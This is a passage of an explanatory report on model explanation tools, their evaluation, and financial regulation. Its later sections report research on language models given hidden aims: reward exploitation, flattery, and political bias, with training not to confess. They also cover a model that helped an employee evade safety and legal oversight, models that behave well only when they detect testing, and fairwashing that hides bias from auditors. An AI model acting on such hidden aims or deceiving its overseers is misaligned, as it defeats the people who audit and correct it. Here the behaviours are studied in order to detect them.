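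Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a test of this kind on image models. They pasted small pictures, such as a smiley face or a green star, into one training image in 3,000 and changed the label. The model then classified images with the smiley face as "bullfrog" 96% of the time, whatever else they showed. They ran 16 attribution methods on images containing the pasted pictures and measured how closely each heatmap matched the picture's position. For comparison, they also tested a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the model.

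Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and a sampling version of Shapley values did modestly better than it on average, but Kernel SHAP did not. These are poor results for an easy task, since each pasted picture covered about 8% of the original training image and the methods received images that contained it. However, the measure is strict. A heatmap that marks the smiley face along with several other things gets a low score, even if a person would notice the face at once.

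A test on audio had a better result. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs to the training recordings of a model that recognises emotions. One explanation method located the coughs with an average score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper concludes that such explanations would expose the problem to a developer who didn't know about it. The test doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it only used recordings that contained a cough. In the paper's example, the explanation also gave the cough some importance for a model trained on clean recordings. That may have been correct, since this model was probably trained on few coughs and may have reacted to an unfamiliar sound, but a developer could still mistake it for the planted fault.

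Planted faults leave out much of what makes real ones difficult:

- **Strength.** Models usually learn a planted association very strongly. Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find, and also that a tool which fails their test isn't necessarily useless.
- **Variety.** Researchers plant faults they can imagine and describe. A real fault may be a slight overreaction to a combination of five ordinary features.
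- **Origin.** The way researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

For the same reasons, a tool that finds every planted fault hasn't shown that it would find every real one.

### How data scientists use the tools

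A heatmap's match with a planted signal is weak evidence of what a professional would do with it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted incomes from American census data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and so needs no second model to explain it. The researchers built the exercise around six common problems.

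| Problem | Found by |
|---|---|
| The data were from 1994 and might no longer apply | 10 of 11 |
| A few explained errors were too little to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Missing ages among high earners had been filled in as 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The same information on education appeared in two features | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

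On average, each person found about two and a half of the six problems. The two that most people found required general knowledge more than a careful reading of the charts. People found the other four in 11 of 44 possible cases. This rate is low, given that the questions directed people to the affected features and any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as a success.

In the missing-ages example, so many high earners had an age of 38 that the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age, and the charts showed a spike there. One participant ran a statistical test on the same flawed data, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The explanation was faithful to the model, but the participant used it to justify the spike instead of asking where it came from. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted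 the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw false explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable rating for deployment. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores in a local explanation represented. People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

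People who used the additive model also read their charts more accurately than people who used SHAP. Neither study included data scientists who worked without a tool, so we can't tell whether the tools helped or hindered their users. The software and its users may have changed since 2020, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that evaluations with experts on real tasks remain rare.

### Bias in language models

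Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on language models. They studied models that detect hate speech in online comments, including BERT and three open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a comment mentioned a group, such as Muslims or women, they swapped in another group and measured how much the probability of the model's verdict changed. They used this change as their measure of bias and checked whether it was larger when the original group's name had a high impact score.

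The best explanation methods in the study helped identify predictions that relied on bias. In one test, the study used a gradient-based method to score the impact of words about race on 4,000 predictions, then split the predictions in half by score. Swapping those words changed the probability by an average of 5.0 percentage points in the high-scoring half and 0.1 in the other half. When asked which of the predictions relied on bias, Qwen3-4B, the language model that had made them, flagged only 86, and these were less biased than the rest. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better than Qwen3-4B but worse than the impact scores. Kernel SHAP was not among the best methods, and the study didn't test LIME.

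This is strong evidence only that explanations can confirm a suspected bias, because the researchers supplied the list of words. The scores for those words would not reveal, for example, that a model treats comments in a certain dialect as hateful. A developer who has the list can also swap the words and directly measure the effect that the scores were predicting. When Wang and colleagues used validation data to rank models by fairness, no explanation method consistently did as well as direct swapping. They therefore advise against choosing a model by its explanations. The explanation methods may have fallen short because training a model to be fairer can also change how its impact scores behave, so that scores from different models are no longer comparable.

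The scores were more useful for repairing models. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a penalty for giving the sensitive words high scores, which reduced several measures of unfairness with little loss of accuracy. Such a penalty could merely hide a model's bias, so they tested whether explanations could still reveal the bias that remained. Occlusion and several gradient-based methods could. Methods based on attention, the weights with which a model combines words, became much less reliable, especially if the penalty had also used attention. An auditor should therefore ask which method the developers used in the penalty, and use a different one.

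The study excluded models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their verdicts depend mostly on the written reasoning, so the scores are less informative about the words in the comment. The results may not apply to the many newer language models that work this way.

Impact scores can also suggest which tests to run. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) studies whether these scores help in choosing words to alter so that the meaning stays the same but a faulty model changes its answer. Running the model on the altered text then tests each suspected fault, so nobody has to judge by eye whether a score looks wrong.

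### Can explanations show that a model has no fault?

Explanations that all look reasonable are weak evidence that a model is sound. As Delzer and Bender point out, a model can rely on a shortcut and still produce a sensible heatmap for every image in which the shortcut is absent. If the shortcut appears in a share $q$ of cases, the chance that a random sample of $n$ explanations includes at least one such case is

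$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a reader needs about $n = 3/q$ randomly chosen explanations, where $q$ is the share of cases that reveal it. A shortcut as rare as the pasted pictures in Casper and colleagues' training data, which appeared in one image in 3,000, would take about 9,000 explanations, or 150 hours of reading at one a minute. If the reader recognises the fault only one time in four, the number rises to about 36,000. Choosing cases more cleverly could reduce it, but not if the data lacks the feature that triggers the fault. Casper and colleagues say this limit applies to every tool that explains a model's behaviour on existing data.

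A developer may also want to hide a model's faults from an auditor. Wang and colleagues cite research in which developers trained models to give sensitive features low impact scores while the predictions stayed biased. Galinkin reports that researchers call this deception "fairwashing". LIME and Kernel SHAP are open to it because they test a model on altered copies of a case, and many of those copies look unlike real cases. A developer could build a model that detects the copies and gives fair predictions for them, but discriminates against real applicants.

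The bank can make a narrower claim with more confidence. It could change the branch on each of 100,000 past applications, rerun the model and report that no prediction moved by more than a tenth of a percentage point. That would be good evidence that the model doesn't use the branch, but not that it treats ethnic groups alike, because the applicant's postcode could carry the same information.

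## What do regulators and courts ask of explanations?

Financial supervisors mostly require firms to understand and control their models, and leave the choice of explanation tool to the firm. European law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions about them. A list of impact scores can help firms meet most of these duties but is rarely enough to meet one on its own.

### Bank supervisors and complex models

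Supervisors' expectations come mainly from guidelines on model risk management, the controls that limit the harm a bank suffers or causes when a model is wrong. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed such guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mention explainability by name, but many other provisions depend on it. For example, in many of the guidelines, supervisors expect senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it, and all the guidelines require people who didn't build the model to check that its design is sound.

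If supervisors read these provisions strictly, complex models will have difficulty meeting them. In a deep neural network, thousands of parameters or more interact in non-linear ways, so nobody can conclusively attribute an output to particular combinations of inputs. The guidelines also require closer checks on riskier models. A model that is hard to explain is likely to get a higher risk rating if the bank uses it for something important, so it would face stricter requirements even though it is less able to meet them.

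SHAP and LIME don't remove this difficulty. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of explanation tools:

| Limitation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its output |
| Instability | A small change in the input produces a very different explanation |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation that holds for some cases fails for a wider population |
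| No ground truth | Nobody has an accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete |
| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation looks plausible |

A bank can measure some of these problems, for instance by slightly altering applications and comparing the explanations. The lack of a ground truth is harder for a supervisor to deal with, because the supervisor can't require a minimum level of correctness that nobody knows how to measure.

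Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think guidelines for critical decisions should require either a readable model or sufficiently informative explanation tools. They expect that a complex model may need several tools, since one may not be informative enough. They also want developers to show how much better a complex model performs than a simpler one. They note that a report by Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute disputes that complex models always predict more accurately.

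Their more controversial proposal is to let banks use some models that fall short of the explainability standard. The shortfall would have to be limited, and the model's performance clearly and significantly better than that of simpler models. In return, the bank would accept extra safeguards:

- **Testing and monitoring.** The bank, and sometimes outsiders, would frequently check that the model's outputs stay consistent under different conditions.
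- **Data and human oversight.** Stricter control of the data and closer supervision by people would compensate for what the explanations leave out.
- **Ways to stop the model.** Automatic "circuit breakers" would halt it in extreme situations, and the bank would have to be ready to withdraw it quickly if a fault appeared.

The paper suggests tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set a minimum for the calculated risk weights.

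These safeguards limit the damage a model can do, but most of them don't explain its decisions. A circuit breaker, for example, may protect the bank in a crisis without telling a rejected applicant why they were rejected. For a supervisor, a ranking of features by impact score is useful in the file on a model, but direct tests, such as changing the branch on past applications to see whether the decisions change, are often better evidence.

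### Insurance supervisors

In a July 2025 paper summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could deploy complex systems if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limitations. Where the risks are high or the tools inadequate, insurers could consider simpler models instead. They could also use a complex model only to challenge and refine a traditional one.

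If an insurer can neither use a simpler model nor explain the complex one well enough, the association recommends documented safeguards such as better data management and human oversight. It also wants systems that may fail in unfamiliar conditions to fail safely or pass the case to a person.

This position is reasonable only if recognising the limitations changes what an insurer does. For example, an insurer could state the baseline and direction of every impact score, since the association's sample explanation for policyholders omits both. It could also rerun the method with a different baseline before relying on the ranking. Adding a general warning to an unchanged chart would help the reader little.

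### How well UK firms understand their models

Firms can use explanation tools without fully understanding their models. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the source of the 64% figure for SHAP, more than half of firms used three or more explainability methods. Yet 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding largely to the use of models from outside suppliers.

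The 2026 edition, with 196 respondents, suggests that this remains a problem. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from other companies. Those companies supplied 39% of all reported systems and 53% of those most important to the business. For these important systems, Legal 500 reports that 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, so they describe those firms rather than the whole industry.

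LIME and Kernel SHAP need only a model's outputs, but to use them, the bank would have to know which features the supplier's model uses and have permission to run it thousands of times. Even then, the scores wouldn't show how the supplier trained the model, and they could become out of date whenever the supplier changed it.

### The revised US guidance

In the United States, the main guidance on model risk no longer covers the newest models. The three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the announcement from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, states that generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) are "not within the scope of this guidance" because both are new and changing quickly.

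The guidance still covers a gradient boosting model that predicts loan repayments. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a consultancy's summary, confirms that the guidance applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. Banks still have responsibility for the systems it excludes. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a software vendor's blog post, quotes a footnote in which the agencies say that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for those systems.

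The guidance creates no enforceable duty, even for the models it covers. The OCC says that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, and expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's older handbook on model risk, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited for an explicit expectation that banks judge whether a model is explainable enough for its intended use. In April the agencies said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds excluded from the guidance, so their position may still change.

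### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

A major European ruling on explanations of credit scores arose after an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had produced a negative automated rating, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, from the Swiss legal publication CDBF. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and the court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked what the company had to do in practice.

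The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to arrive at the result. datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the requirement that this explanation be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

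If the bank handed over all of its model's decision trees, or a record of the application's path through each one, the applicant would still not know why the model predicted 55%.

The Court wanted people to be able to understand which of their data the company had used. A short list of impact scores is easier to read, but it doesn't reliably show this, because unused data can get a nonzero score and used data can score zero. A plain list of the model's inputs would be more reliable.

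The Court also referred to how far different data would have led to a different result. The bank can't work this out from the refused applicant's score of −18 percentage points for debt, so it would have to change the data and run the model again. It could then say, for example, that with debt at 35% of income and no missed payments, the prediction would have been 72%, enough for the loan.

Finally, the list covers only the model. The bank also requires a prediction of at least 70%, and an explanation of its procedure should include this threshold. A few scores, together with the inputs, the threshold and a tested example of a different outcome, would probably meet the Court's standard. This is an inference, because the case was about an unexplained credit rating rather than SHAP.

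A company can't avoid the duty merely by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It may have to disclose the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The customer may then see less than the authority or court does. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* identifies the balance between these interests as one of the main issues in the case.

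### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Such systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud, and those that assess risks or set prices for life and health insurance. The table covers the three articles most relevant to explanations.

| Article | What the Act requires | What impact scores can contribute |
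|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The organisation using a system must have enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately | Help with interpretation, if the instructions state the baseline, units and limitations |
| 14, human oversight | The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it | Some help with interpretation, but no authority or time to intervene |
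| 86, right to an explanation | An affected person can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The features that moved the prediction, but not how the bank used it |

Article 13 doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other method. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, but it also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. People in experiments often followed wrong predictions despite seeing explanations, so a chart of impact scores is weak evidence that a bank has met this requirement.

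Article 86 of the EU AI Act could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes using a high-risk system's output. The right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

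Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act don't apply to credit models yet. The AI Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the duties in the chapter that contains them. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and National Law Review lists credit assessment among the affected uses. For high-risk AI built into products, Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028.

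It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, so a delay to their duties doesn't automatically change its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the chapter with the postponed duties. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that a refused applicant can already rely on Article 86 or that they must wait until December 2027.

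### Can impact scores help someone contest a decision?

An impact score describes a model's behaviour but doesn't justify it, so a person can understand a decision without being able to challenge it. Suppose the bank tells an applicant that their branch lowered the prediction by 3 percentage points. The applicant knows that the branch mattered, but not why the bank considers this fair or whether it has evidence that the branch predicts repayment.

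The bank also has an interest in how the explanation looks. It chooses the method, baseline and feature grouping, and two defensible choices can give different reasons for the same refusal. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), in which Bordt and colleagues argue that such explanations don't work when the parties have opposing interests, because the explanations are inherently ambiguous, the company can manipulate them, and they can't supply a unique, true reason for a decision.

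The argument for using the scores is that they give people a starting point for challenging a decision, which they often need. If the bank has wrongly recorded two missed payments, a list with missed payments near the top shows the applicant which record to check. Giving the applicant the full algorithm would make the error harder to find. A data protection authority or court could then examine technical details that the applicant can't assess or the company wants to keep secret.

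This defence is convincing for factual errors, provided that the list includes the incorrect feature. It is weaker when the information is correct but the applicant objects to its use. The applicant would then need the bank's reasons for using the feature and the results of tests on the model, which the scores don't include. If the bank supplies only scores, it also chooses which features the applicant will think to dispute.

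The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judges explanations mainly by their effect on customers. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the good and bad practices that the regulator published in October. The FCA accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. But it expects customers to understand when a firm uses AI, the AI's role and limits, and what they can do if something goes wrong. It criticises firms for giving technical explanations that customers can't understand, and for focusing on how a model works instead of showing that it produces good outcomes.

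A chart of SHAP scores in log-odds would therefore be a poor explanation for most borrowers, even if it was accurate. The FCA also found that some firms assumed their AI's outputs were clear without checking. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes a better example, a firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints. Before using the new wording, the firm tested it on customers, who found it clearer. This is useful evidence about readability, but a bank explaining a refusal should also test whether customers draw the right conclusions.

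### Doubts about human review

Supervisors often propose human oversight where explanations fall short, but some financial officials now doubt that checking individual outputs is the best safeguard. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, had suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in the system's decisions, for example by approving each one.

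Banks and insurers have raised similar doubts. In discussions held in late 2025 and reported in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants thought agentic AI made it harder to keep a human in the loop, and several wanted risk management to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. They also said the traditional emphasis on understanding how inputs lead to outputs was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. These firms would benefit from lighter explanation requirements, so their view isn't neutral, but the practical difficulty is real. For example, an officer who reviews 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

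Others still see a role for human review. The AI Consortium, which advises the Bank of England and the FCA, discussed explanations of generative AI in June. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one workshop proposed judging explainability by whether people understand the decision-making and whether the system behaves as intended. The workshop listed human review as one way to achieve this, alongside records of decisions and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. In its October publication, the FCA also asks for meaningful human oversight and warns against treating it as a box-ticking exercise.

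Firms currently rely heavily on people to check what AI agents do. In the 2026 survey, 80% of full respondents had deployed agents, mostly to recommend actions that humans then decided on and carried out. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

Accountability can't fully replace these checks. A senior manager personally responsible for a model has a reason to have it tested and to withdraw it if it fails, but is unlikely to notice one applicant's wrongful refusal. To correct that refusal, someone with the power to change the decision must review the case. Supervisors could ask banks to show that such reviews work by mixing known wrong predictions into officers' normal caseload and reporting how many the officers overrule.

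## Which forms of explanation help identify risk in large models?

The best evidence depends on the risk, but for most of the questions in this table, an experiment on the model is better than a list of impact scores.

| Question | Most useful evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use a forbidden feature? | Change the feature, rerun the model and count the changed decisions | Other features that carry the same information |
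| Does it treat groups differently? | Compare approval and error rates between groups | The cause of a difference |
| Will it fail in new conditions? | Test it on data from another place or period | Conditions nobody thought to test |
| Has training given it an unwanted aim? | Audit it with varied prompts and examine its internal computations | Aims that affect its behaviour only in rare situations |
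| Has its behaviour changed in use? | Monitor its outputs and errors | Errors that nobody notices or records |

### Direct testing

Suppose a bank wants to know whether an applicant's postcode affects its lending decisions. It can find out in four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 past applications at random and record the model's decision on each.
2. Give every applicant a postcode from one particular district and leave everything else alone.
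3. Run the model again and count the decisions that change.
4. Calculate a margin of error.

If 30 decisions change, the rate is 3%. The 95% interval comes from the formula

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is 0.03, $n$ is 1,000 and $z$ is 1.96. It runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%.

Even if no decision changes, the true rate could be above zero. A rate of $q$ would leave all 1,000 decisions unchanged with probability $(1-q)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about 0.3%. The bank can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3%. If it makes 100,000 decisions a year, up to 300 of them could still depend on the postcode.

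The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose 24 of the 30 applicants lost their loan when they "moved" to the district, and 6 gained one. If the district were as likely to help as to harm, a split this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The bank should also record how much each prediction changed, because a postcode that lowers every prediction by one percentage point may change few decisions.

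Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times. They write that this can outperform many complex attribution methods.

The test has three main weaknesses. First, it misses stand-ins, such as the branch in the earlier example. The bank might approve 74% of applicants from one ethnic group and 62% from another even though the model never receives anyone's ethnicity. Comparing approval rates would reveal this gap but wouldn't prove unfair treatment, since the groups may also differ in income or debt. The bank would then have to find out which features produce the gap and whether it can justify using them.

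Second, either of two features can be enough to produce the same result. If the model marks down anyone whose postcode or branch is in a certain district, moving only the postcode out of that district changes nothing for customers of the local branch. The bank would have to change both features together, and a model with 20 features has 190 possible pairs.

Third, the altered applications may be unrealistic, as they can be with SHAP. An applicant who pays £300 a month in rent may end up with a postcode where nobody pays less than £2,000. Swapping postcodes only between similar districts reduces this problem, but the test then covers fewer differences between places.

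Past applications also can't show how the model would behave in conditions they don't cover, such as a recession. The bank can get some idea by training a version of the model on older applications and testing it on later ones, or by leaving one region out of the training data and testing the model there. Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifier relied on email headers, a flaw that can go unnoticed when the test data resembles the training data.

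### Experiments on language models

A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to run both the original and the edited prompt several times and compare how often the behaviour occurs.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates the search for unexpected model behaviour and its causes. It collects 30 replies to each of tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI model picks out unexpected behaviour in the replies. An AI agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt to find the cause, and a separate AI judge checks how well the results support the agent's explanation.

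In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that produced random numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 replies, the model gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names had misled the model. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The agent traced this to the model's instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

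A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with cheaper AI models. Karvonen and colleagues treat the measured results as reliable, but they expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong. An edit may also change several things at once, or affect the replies for no identifiable reason. A model's written reasoning can suggest edits to try, but it may omit or misstate what led to the answer.

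### Counterfactual explanations

Direct testing starts with a change and observes the result, whereas a counterfactual explanation starts with the desired result and searches for the smallest change that would produce it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For the bank's model $f$ and an applicant $x$, the search can take the form

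$$\min_{x'} \; \sum_j \frac{|x_j - x'_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \ge 0.70$$

Here $x'$ is the altered application and $s_j$ is the typical spread of feature $j$ among applicants. Dividing by $s_j$ makes changes in different units comparable.

The refused applicant from the first example had debt of 48% of income and two missed payments. Suppose the typical spread is 10 percentage points for debt and one for missed payments, and the search finds two ways to reach the bank's threshold of 70%:

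| Change | Size of change | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Debt falls to 35%, no missed payments | 1.3 + 2 = 3.3 | 72% |
| Debt falls to 24% | 2.4 | 70% |

The search would return the second. Unlike a conclusion drawn from an impact score, this statement about the model is certain to be correct, because the software has run the model on the altered application. The applicant could still be refused a loan, because the bank may retrain its model before they reapply, and paying off debt may use up savings that also count towards the prediction.

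The smallest change isn't always the most useful. An applicant can't erase last year's missed payments or become younger, so the bank should restrict the search to changes people can make. Even then there may be many answers, and the bank chooses which to give. An applicant who hears only about debt won't learn that an extra year in the same job would also have been enough.

To search for risks, an auditor can instead let the software change only features that shouldn't matter, such as the branch, and count the refused applicants who would have been approved with such a change. Each one is a specific case to investigate. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the search may be incomplete and other features may carry the same information.

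### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks banks and courts should use interpretable models rather than try to explain complex ones. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also disputes that complex models are generally more accurate when the data has meaningful columns, such as income and age. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well.

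Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula that predicts whether criminal defendants in Florida will commit another crime. A model with three readable rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules may well be unfair, since they treat young men and young women differently. But anyone can see this difference, and a defendant can check whether the court has the right age and number of offences.

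The most common objection to readable models is that complex ones sometimes predict better. Candelon, Evgeniou and Martens found that the two were about equally accurate on almost 70% of their datasets. That supports trying a readable model first, but in a substantial minority of cases the readable model was less accurate. For a bank that makes 100,000 decisions a year, losing one percentage point of accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions.

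People may still miss faults in a model they can read. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a simple model's coefficients were often worse at correcting its mistake than people who did not. This is a reason to test how people use readable models, but it doesn't justify preferring unreadable ones. A developer can prove that a short decision tree never uses the postcode by reading its questions, but can't prove this from impact scores.

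Rudin's argument is weakest for tasks that involve ordinary language, because no short list of rules can do what a large language model does. A bank could still use the language model only to extract the income and debt from an applicant's documents, and use a readable model to make the decision. The bank would then just have to check whether the extracted figures are correct, which is far easier than explaining a language model's decision.

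### What internal analysis adds

Mechanistic interpretability may help with questions that changing the input can't settle. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested, but doesn't mention it in its output. A tester can't easily write a second prompt that differs only in whether the model believes it is being tested.

Researchers start from a network's activations, the numbers its internal parts produce while it processes a text. The sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool, describes these numbers as a combination of a few patterns, called latents, from a large collection. Researchers then name each latent after the texts that activate it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a plain-language history, this approach looked much less promising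 by 2024 and 2025. Different teams produced different maps of the same model, and the maps generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as detecting lies.

A name based on examples is only a guess about what a latent does. Researchers can test the guess by switching the latent off, strengthening it, or replacing its value with one recorded from another text, and then checking whether the output changes as they would expect from the name. If a bank thought that a latent represented the applicant's neighbourhood, it could switch the latent off, rerun 1,000 decisions and count how many changed. It should also switch off other latents of similar strength for comparison, since almost any damage to a network may change some outputs.

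In a study of a model trained to misbehave, OpenAI researchers first compared 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and picked the 100 latents whose contributions differed most. Many of these latents had links to words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "outrage". The researchers then measured separately whether each latent caused the bad behaviour, because a latent can be active during misbehaviour without producing it.

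Like direct testing, interventions can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally, so its output may show little about normal use. Also, if the network has a second way to reach the same answer, switching off one part has no effect even though that part normally matters.

### Audits of models with planted aims

Researchers test whether auditors can detect an unwanted aim by giving a model such an aim and asking people or AI agents to find it. *AuditBench* describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to have the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. But people can take part in such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

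*AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor. Each of its models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising researchers' work only if they say they work at Anthropic. The developers also trained the models not to confess. The table shows how often the agent found the behaviour when it could talk to the model and use one other tool.

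| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI prompts the model to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes the openings of replies for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Internal activations adjusted to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools used no information from inside the model. For the models easiest to audit, tools that use internal activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For the hardest ones, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points. The adjustment for honesty did harm because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

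Even these modest success rates may overstate how often a real audit would succeed. The agent had ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. The agent also knew that there was a behaviour to find, which a real auditor doesn't know. *AuditBench* doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden aim in a normal model. But the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now old model, and newer models may do better.

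It is also uncertain whether tools that find planted aims would find natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three internal tools that had succeeded in earlier audits. An AI agent read a conversation and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two main models studied. The tools' outputs usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but one tool's outputs connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

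Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted aims are easier to find because narrow training leaves unusual traces. If a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active inside the model but absent from the conversation. A natural fault is more often an overreaction to something in the conversation, so nothing looks out of place.

Planting an aim in a model can also make the tools look worse than they are. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had released for such tests, and found that the training had damaged many of them. Some repeated themselves in ordinary conversation or could no longer give reasons for a decision. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, one internal tool worked better the more general knowledge a model had kept (correlation 0.76).

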